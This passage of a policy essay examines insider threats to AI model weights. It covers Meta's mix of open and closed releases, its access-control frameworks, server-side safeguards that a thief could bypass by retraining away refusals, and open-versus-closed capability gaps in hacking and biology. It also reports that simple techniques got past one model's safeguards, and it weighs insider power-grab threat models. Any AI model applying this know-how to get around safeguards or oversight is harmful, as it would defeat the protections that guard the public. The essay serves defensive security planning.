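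Openness makes one of these controls harder to apply. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers keep their filters secret and divide knowledge of them between teams, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who know how a filter works can evade it. A fully open developer publishes its filter, but outsiders can inspect the code that selects and orders the training data, which an insider could also tamper with. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a hash of its whole dataset in advance and use random numbers from a public source to choose which parts to use. This would stop an insider from deciding exactly which data the model is trained on. They say this needs more research, partly because it might make the model worse.

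All these measures slow people down, and *AI Integrity* expects companies to resist them for that reason. It considers insider attacks moderately likely, though less likely than attacks by governments, but this judgement isn't based on a measured rate. A small developer might reasonably start with the easiest measures, such as restricting write access and requiring two approvals for a release.

Executives can often overrule an access list. They can also present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. A two-person rule gives little protection if the second person reports to the first, so the approval should come from someone the executive cannot fire.

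## How much publishers of weights now keep closed

A developer needs controls against tampering even if it publishes everything it trains, but its need for controls against copying depends on what it keeps closed. Premise 5, that a developer which publishes weights has no others worth guarding, holds only if the developer publishes the weights of all its models.

### Meta since July 2025

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that helps people pursue their own goals. He wanted the world to share its benefits "as broadly as possible", but added a caveat. Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, read this as a sign that Meta was changing how it planned to release models.

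Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new lab, on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, people could use the model through Meta's AI app and website, and Meta planned to release a version under an open-source licence. Meta may therefore have intended from the start to keep the weights closed only temporarily.

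Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave safety as the reason for withholding the weights. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology. He thought rival companies were running into the same problem as their models grew.

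Meta's test results, described below, support him on the biological risk, but that risk was probably not the only reason. In 2025, when Muse Spark was at most in its early stages, senior members of the lab reportedly discussed building a closed model. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4. Meta also told the US government in 2024 that publishing a model might not always make business sense.

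In August 2026, Meta began to publish weights again. Its new release, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay against "an extreme concentration of power" over AI. He promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model, and to let the company's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta's commitment to open weights had "blurred" over the past year as it mixed open and proprietary releases.

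Meta continued to mix API and open-weight releases in October. On the 12th, it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes access through an API. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports Meta's claim that the new family could compete at the frontier. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most powerful open-weight model from any US company.

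| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept the weights and used the model in its own products |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept the weights and opened an API for outside developers |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Offered access through an API |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Published the weights |

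Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to Reuters' *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Two desktop Macs can run it. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) gives their combined memory as one terabyte, enough for only about one byte per weight. An insider who ran Muse Spark Open at home would be doing what anyone with two expensive computers can do, as stated in premise 3.

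But Meta kept the first Muse Spark private for 190 days and published an open version only after it had something better to sell. *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder is larger and more expensive to run than Muse Spark, and that Wang's team has begun work on "larger and more scaled models". If Meta treats Muse Wonder the same way, it will always have a private model that is better than its public ones. "It's not that everything we do is open source either," Zuckerberg said, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

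Meta is an open-weight developer in the sense that it publishes some strong models. A developer can do that and still hold unpublished weights worth stealing, as Meta has continuously since April 2026.

### Two versions of Meta's promises on access

Meta has written rules for protecting dangerous models, and changed their wording as it moved towards closed ones. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta (2025) sorted models into three levels of risk and set rules on development, release and security for each. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it on 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. Both cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and both use the word "exfiltration", which here means getting weights out of the company's systems without permission.

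| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development. Access is "strictly limited to a small number of experts", with protection against hacking or exfiltration as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" | Develop with mitigations. Meta starts "heightened access controls to model weights" under named officials, to prevent tampering or exfiltration as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
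| High | Do not release. Access is "limited to a core research team", with protection against hacking or exfiltration | Deploy with mitigations. Meta starts "heightened access controls to model weights" and other protections against tampering or exfiltration |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Release. Security depends on the release strategy | Deploy. Security depends on the deployment strategy |

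Under the 2025 wording, employees knew roughly who was allowed to use a high-risk model, so someone outside the core research team who had access to one would have known that something was wrong. "Heightened" controls could mean a list of 20 people or 2,000, so an employee or a regulator would find it harder to show that Meta had broken its promise.

Meta explains part of the change by saying that the security needed at the critical level, including strict limits on who can reach the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development needs a broader team. This conflict didn't arise in 2025, because Meta promised then to stop developing a critical model that it could not make safer. A few experts are enough to investigate a model that nobody is improving. The newer rule lets development continue once Meta has tested safeguards that bring the risk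 down to moderate or lower, and a larger group then needs access again. RAND's experts disagreed about whether limiting access to a number of people in the low tens is workable, and Meta has sided with those who doubted it.

In other respects the 2026 version is stronger. Unlike the 2025 version, it mentions tampering, so it covers integrity as well as confidentiality. Meta also says it protects the frontier models it releases with a baseline of controls against "internal and external threat actors". It promises to describe its weight security in a public report with each such release and, where appropriate, to give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. More models may also count as critical. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without it. Now continued development only has to be such that it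 could "substantially contribute" to one.

In both versions, Meta limits its promise to what is "commercially practicable" only at the critical level. Read literally, its promise about high-risk models is therefore firmer than its promise about the most dangerous ones.

The rule for moderate-risk models ties security to how Meta plans to release them. This makes sense if the plan holds, because Meta has little reason to guard a harmless model that it will publish next month. But plans change, as they did with Behemoth, and a model that looks moderate-risk at an early checkpoint may look riskier at a later one. By then, many employees may already have copies made under the looser rules.

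The official in charge also has a conflict of interest. Wang runs the lab that builds the models. As chief AI officer, he also approves their deployment and shares oversight of access to critical models with the director of alignment and risk, whose work he supervises. Employees may report violations anonymously, and Meta forbids retaliation, but the reports go to Wang and the director as well as to an internal governance team. An employee who suspected Wang of misusing a model would therefore have to report it partly to him. Zuckerberg promised the independent directors power over the criteria for releasing models, and Meta could extend that power to cover who has access before release.

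The controls themselves are described only in outline. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* from April 2026 lists five:

- a central inventory of weights, with a process for finding copies that nobody has registered;
- a sensitivity score for each checkpoint, with tighter controls for higher scores;
- limits on who can read or write weights;
- continuous monitoring for unauthorised access, tampering or theft;
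- intelligence work on possible attackers.

Scoring each checkpoint separately suits a company that publishes some models and keeps others private, because it can relax the rules only for the published ones. But Meta doesn't say how many people have access or which of RAND's security levels it has reached, so outsiders can't tell whether its programme for guarding weights would stop an employee from taking them.

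The wording may already have changed again. By October, Meta was referring to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" when it described the safeguards on Muse Wonder and the release criteria for Muse Spark Open. Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026) reports the Muse Wonder reference.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

When Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, it rated the model's risk with and without safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates the model without safeguards "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta could not rule out the same rating for cyberattacks. With safeguards, the risk falls to "moderate or lower", the level Meta requires for release.

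Some of the safeguards are in the weights, because Meta trained the model to refuse certain requests. The others run on Meta's servers, where Meta looks for patterns in each user's requests over time and tries to deter people who keep attempting misuse. Meta tested the model in three forms: on its own, as part of the full hosted system, and in a "Helpful" version that never had the refusal training.

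An insider who copied the weights could run the model without the server's safeguards and train away its refusals. The Helpful version has no refusals to remove. The rating Meta gave before safeguards is therefore the one that applies to a stolen copy, while "moderate or lower" applies only to the model that customers use. Theft by an insider is thus a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

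It is hard to tell how much protection each part provides. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7 per cent of requests in a test related to biological weapons, but Meta ran that test on the full hosted system, so the result doesn't show what the weights would do alone. For one cybersecurity test in April, Meta reported results both with and without the rest of the system. Attackers got the first Muse Spark to comply 9.0 per cent of the time on its own and 8.2 per cent of the time in the full system, so nearly all the refusals in that test came from the weights. Those refusals help Meta against ordinary users but not against a thief who can retrain the model.

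Meta's safety case for a closed model also assumes that the weights stay private. Its testers left malicious retraining out of the April assessment because they assumed users would not have the weights. Under the 2026 framework, when Meta tests the safeguards on a model it doesn't plan to publish, it takes into account that fewer people can reach the model and that security measures keep others out. That is reasonable, but it means weakening the security also weakens the argument that the model was safe to deploy. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the same standards apply to open, API and closed models, but only a closed model relies on access controls to meet them.

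Meta adopted the "high risk" cyber rating as a precaution, so it does not mean that a thief could immediately do serious harm. The test results were mixed. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 per cent of a public set of hacking exercises at the first attempt. But when Meta gave it known flaws in real software and two hours to turn each into a working attack, it succeeded in 5 of 869 cases. OpenAI reported 216 successes for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta also compared the first Muse Spark with three unnamed open-source models on problems that might hold back someone trying to make or use a biological or chemical weapon. One of the three scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, so a thief interested only in biology might have done about as well by downloading that model for free. Muse Spark did better on chemical threats, with 66.7 against 53.3.

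The server's safeguards can't go with Muse Spark Open's weights. Meta's 2026 framework therefore requires testers to assume that attackers can retrain an open model, and to train it on dangerous subjects themselves to see how capable it could become. Mint reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify it, and that the model met the company's release criteria. Extra training in refusal would not by itself deal with the biological risk that Wang described, since people could undo that training.

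Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the public version, or it may have decided that a model with that knowledge adds little to what people can already download. If the hosted Muse Spark contains knowledge that the public version lacks, its weights are still worth guarding from insiders, even though anyone can download a model with nearly the same name. If the two are much the same, Meta can relax its controls on copying the hosted version and concentrate on Muse Wonder.

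### Other developers

Most companies now publish the weights of some models and keep other models closed. The table gives examples from each developer as of October 2026, not a full list of its models. A dash means that the sources used here mention no closed model, though the company may have one.

| Developer | Published weights | Closed model | Also withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6 Astra | Training data and methods |
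| Google | Gemma models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Training data and methods |
| xAI | The first Grok model, in 2024 | Newer Grok models | Source code that it treats as a trade secret |
| Mistral | Large 4, on 29 October 2026 | Security variant of Large 4 for selected partners | Data and methods behind the variant |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, by August 2026 | – | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, by August 2026 | – | – |
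| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, by August 2026 | – | Training data and detailed settings for R1 |

OpenAI, Google and xAI each publish some models' weights but sell access to stronger models whose weights they keep closed. The argument that publication makes insider controls irrelevant is therefore weak for these companies. OpenAI has no reason to stop an employee from copying gpt-oss-120b, but it still has reason to stop one from copying GPT-6 Astra. All three companies compete with Anthropic, which has never published its models' weights, and they have the same reasons as Anthropic to guard their best models.

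The argument that publishing weights makes insider access controls irrelevant is strongest where a company still publishes its best finished model. That now happens mainly in China. Business Standard names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Flash as open-weight models that rival the top US systems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Mint also names Z.ai among the Chinese developers that have made progress with open weights. Mistral, the main European example, has published its largest model, Large 4.

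An insider at Moonshot who copied Kimi K3 would gain nothing. If Moonshot publishes each flagship soon after finishing it, only its unfinished weights are worth stealing most of the time. Moonshot can then reasonably spend less than Meta does on preventing copying, though it still needs controls against tampering.

Even these companies are not purely open. Mistral, for example, keeps a security variant of Large 4 private. Meta was once the best example of a company that published its flagship, and its engineers had openly shared research and models for a decade before it withheld Muse Spark. If Moonshot or DeepSeek also began withholding its flagship, it would probably be because one particular model turned out to be dangerous or profitable, and the company might not know this until training was under way.

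### Can a company add the controls when it closes a model?

A defender of the argument could accept all this and still argue that a company such as Moonshot doesn't need insider controls while it publishes everything, and can add them when it decides to keep a model private.

That would work for some controls. Cutting an access list, requiring a second person to approve each copy, and closing the accounts of people who have left mainly require a decision by someone with authority. Logging takes some engineering, but any large company already keeps logs of other systems. A determined security team could probably do most of this within weeks, although nobody appears to have measured it.

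Other controls need new tools, hardware or habits:

| What the control requires | Examples | Could a company add it at the last minute? |
|---|---|---|
| A decision and some administration | Shorter access lists; two approvals for a copy; spot checks of logs | Mostly yes |
| New tools for researchers | Interfaces that let people study a model without copying it | Probably not without delaying research |
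| New hardware or buildings | Hardware limits on outbound data; isolated networks; sealed processors | No |
| Protection that nobody had achieved by 2024 | RAND's SL5 | No |

The need to replace research tools is probably the most common obstacle. A company that suddenly banned debugging software that fails RAND's SL3 conditions would have to replace it or accept slower research, probably just as it was trying to finish its most valuable model. Even Anthropic, which has always kept its weights private, could not stop sophisticated insiders in February 2026, so a company that starts later should not expect to do so in the few months before a launch.

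Meta spent about nine months building Muse Spark and published an open version a little over six months after launch. A company that began work on isolated hardware when it launched a similar model might not finish before it published the weights, so the most expensive controls may not be worth starting for a single model. They make more sense for a company that expects to have a series of closed models, as Meta now does, because hardware installed for one model also protects the next.

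Taking someone off an access list doesn't delete the copies they already have. If 200 employees can copy checkpoints during training, and one in 20 does so for ordinary work, ten people will have copies. A company that cuts the list to 20 people on the day it decides to withhold the model still has to find those copies. Most of the ten will cooperate, but the search depends on a record of who copied what, which the company has only if it was logging from the start. Meta's process for finding unregistered weights suggests that even a company with a central inventory expects to have missed some.

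The warning may also come early in training, before the company has thought much about release. Wang said Muse Spark's risks appeared at that stage. If Meta had planned to publish the model and had let any employee access its checkpoints until the tests came back, a dangerous version could have been on many computers before anyone decided to protect it.

A developer can avoid this by treating every large training run as if it might produce a closed model. From the first checkpoint, it would keep an access list and a log and enforce a two-approval rule, then relax the limits on copying once it publishes the weights. These measures are fairly cheap, and the log and approvals also help against tampering. Isolated networks and special hardware can wait until the developer expects to keep a flagship model private, provided it decides this when planning the model rather than just before launch.

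Meta had such a programme in place for its first closed flagship, despite its long record of openness. But it is one of the largest technology companies, and its security staff were already protecting the personal data of billions of people. Moonshot and Mistral are much smaller and would probably need longer to set one up, so they have more reason to start with the cheap controls before they need them.

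## What advantage an insider gets from a model kept closed

A closed model gives an insider an advantage only if it can do something that downloadable models can't. An OpenAI employee who wants to break into a network has no reason to risk being caught misusing the company's model if a downloadable one would work. By recent measurements, the best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The value of that lead depends on the task and on how many processors the insider can use.

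### How far behind the open models are

The research institute Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models, using its combined score for models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and calculated how long before that day the leading models had reached about the same level. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

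This method favours open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's score itself to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is more useful here, because someone choosing between two models wants the one that is probably better, even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

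Even six months may be too short an estimate. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contains a possible example of the first problem. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1. The private test may be harder, so tuning need not explain all of the wider gap.

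Hacking has been measured more than any other dangerous skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the other, models attacked simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

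Other estimates are similar. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a general comparison from April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest figure, based on a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking skills.

| Who measured | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
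| Epoch AI | General | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
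| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These rows use different tests and different models, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI did find a narrower gap than in its earlier tests, which put open models 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. But it warned that the narrower gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026.

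On one biology test, a leading closed model did only slightly better than an open one. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. An insider who wanted only this kind of help would have gained almost nothing by using the closed model instead. But the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and a test on which all the leading models score alike may miss differences that would appear on a harder one. This is also a single result, more than a year old. In 2026 Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk"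 for biology without safeguards, which suggests that open and closed models should be compared again.

### What a few months are worth

A lead in months can be converted into the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, a lead of *m* months multiplies it by 2 to the power of *m*/4. The table also shows the result for a seven-month doubling time.

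| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 months | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |

If the best downloadable model could manage ten-hour tasks, an insider with a four-month lead could use a model on 20-hour tasks. With a seven-month lead, the limit would be about 34 hours.

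The calculation is rough because Epoch AI and the two government institutes measured test scores, not task length, and a model may be further ahead in one skill than in another. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If progress sped up so that task length doubled every two months, a four-month lead would mean tasks four times as long instead of twice as long. The advantage can therefore grow even if the gap in months stays the same, which would matter most at a company whose models were speeding up its own research.

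A factor of 2 can be decisive when a task is just beyond the weaker model, though it may make little difference to someone whose tasks are all short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Moonshot's new model with the leading closed ones. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was an attack that could run any code on the victim's machine, which the best closed models achieved for about 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 for none.

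Someone with a weaker model can partly compensate by making more attempts. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the most capable closed model completed it in seven of ten. If those rates were exact and each attempt were independent, a person using Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while a person with the closed model would need two. But ten attempts are too few to estimate either rate precisely, and the simulated network has no defenders, whereas an early failure on a real network might alert the victim. More attempts may not help at all with a task like the Chrome attacks, where Kimi K3 never succeeded.

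### An insider's lead differs from the industry's gap

The published estimates compare models from different companies, usually an open Chinese model with a closed American one. But an employee's advantage depends on what their own employer has published and what it has kept closed.

OpenAI offers an unusually clean comparison because it released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a closed one, GPT-5, two days apart in August 2025. Epoch AI scores the open model at 140.8 and the closed one at 150.0. The gap of 9.2 points compares with an average of 8 between the best open and closed models in early 2026. OpenAI had offered o3-mini, which scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b, since January, so its published weights were at least six months behind its closed models when they came out.

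At Moonshot, the same lead lasted days. The company launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. With task length doubling every four months, it grows by about 6 per cent in 11 days.

However, an insider gains less than the lead over the employer's own published model suggests, because outsiders can use any company's published model. Two weeks before GPT-5 came out, Alibaba published a version of Qwen3 that scores 145.8. Someone at OpenAI who misused GPT-5 would have gained about 4 points over that model, less than half of GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120b, and the margins of error for GPT-5 and Qwen3 overlap. Meta's closed Muse Spark scores 155.1, and within twelve days of its launch anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6.

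Insiders, however, can also use a model before launch, while it is still in testing. That period lasted about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. If the public gap is four months, six weeks of private use raise the lead to nearly five and a half months, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5. Six months of private use raise it to ten months, which corresponds to a factor of 5.7. The ten-month lead is probably an upper estimate, because the model may improve during testing and GPT-4 dates from a time when companies released models less often.

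Rivals and the public cannot use a closed model before launch, and afterwards customers can send it requests, which the company screens and records. An insider who can switch off those safeguards keeps an advantage over customers, even though both use the same weights. CAISI's comparison comes close to measuring this advantage, because it tested the closed US models with their server-side safeguards turned off. On a version of the Chrome test scored by how far each attack got, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

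### Computing capacity

Using a model's weights requires running the model, and the largest open models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so the processors for one copy would cost about $875,000. Storing the weights at lower precision would reduce the cost, but the hardware would still be more expensive than a home computer.

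Most people who download such a model can rent the hardware instead of buying it. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Computing capacity is therefore hardly an obstacle to a single attack. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the leading models within a year.

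Computing capacity matters much more to someone who wants to run many models at once. A criminal group would have to pay $460,000 for ten thousand attempts like AISI's with GLM-5.2 and find a provider willing to sell that much capacity, and it would leave a trail of accounts and invoices. An employee of a large AI company could use processors the company already owns.

If an insider at a hypothetical firm with 100,000 H100s diverted 1 per cent of them, those 1,000 processors could run 125 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, at eight processors per copy. An outsider would have to spend about $25 million to buy the same hardware. Meta published Llama's weights in 2024, so both have access to the same model, but the insider can run far more copies, each of which can handle many requests at once.

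This advantage is much smaller at a developer with few processors, such as a university laboratory. It is also smaller when the task can't be divided among copies of the model. A hundred copies can search a hundred programs for security flaws, but they may not find a flaw that is too difficult for any single copy to find.

### Logging what runs on the company's machines

A firm with large computing capacity therefore has a reason to record internal use even of a model whose weights anyone can obtain. The developer can still see which jobs are running on its own computers and stop them. The lack of oversight that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe for open-weight models in the *International AI Safety Report* applies to copies run on other people's computers.

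Ordinary weight-access logs would miss an employee who downloaded the public copy from Hugging Face and ran that instead. A record of such use has to come from the system that assigns processors to jobs. It should show who started each job, how many processors it used, for how long and for what stated purpose. Most large developers presumably keep some of this information already, because processor time is expensive and teams compete for it.

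The amount of computing alone won't reveal misuse. A thousand processors running Llama for a week might be producing training data for the next model, which is a normal use, or looking for ways into a competitor's network. Somebody needs to compare the job's stated purpose with a sample of what the model was asked to do and what it did. Connections from the job to outside computers are another useful sign, since generating training data doesn't usually require them.

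Recording every request would be intrusive and would produce a huge amount of text. For published models, a firm could reasonably keep detailed records only of jobs that use more than a certain number of processors, because an employee using fewer can do little that a member of the public couldn't do with a rented server. For a closed model that is better than any public one, even a small job may be dangerous, so the threshold should be much lower or zero. In either case, someone outside the executives' control should be able to read the records.

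### Exclusive access

The danger of the power grab described in *AI Behind Closed Doors* is greatest when a small group has the only model of its kind and enough processors to run it at scale, and nobody is watching what the group does.

An insider's exclusive access can end even when another company is the one that publishes. When Moonshot publishes a model nearly as good as the one an American executive is keeping closed, the executive loses most of the advantage.

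The protection this gives depends on how quickly the plotters can act. A four-month lead gives limited help with a two-year project, because opponents will have better models than the one the plotters started with long before the project ends. It is more than enough for an attack that takes a week and can't be undone, such as stealing a government's files.

Opponents also need time to use what they receive. Defenders who find a security flaw must still write a fix and get it to everyone who runs the software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. Given security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users, the model produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Equal access to GLM-5.3 did not protect those users while they waited for the update. Zhang argues more generally that an attacker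 needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

A company can make access to a model less exclusive without publishing its weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered a similar kind of ability as a free download. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so they have an interest in presenting limited release favourably. But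 AISI, which sells no models, also regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

A longer gap gives trusted defenders more time before criminals can download a comparable model, but it also gives a dishonest insider more time with a model that few others have. Limited release handles this trade-off reasonably well if the early users include people who could discover or resist abuse by the company, but badly if the company shares its model only with friendly customers and its own executives. Anthropic chose the defenders in its programme, so their access depended on the judgement of the people whose power they might need to check.

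Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave safety as the reason. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason for such a delay before. The delay gave Z.ai time to add safeguards, but it also meant that, for a while, Z.ai's own staff were among the few people who could have run one of the most capable hacking models without them. A developer that holds back a dangerous model to protect the public therefore needs its strictest insider controls while the weights are unpublished.
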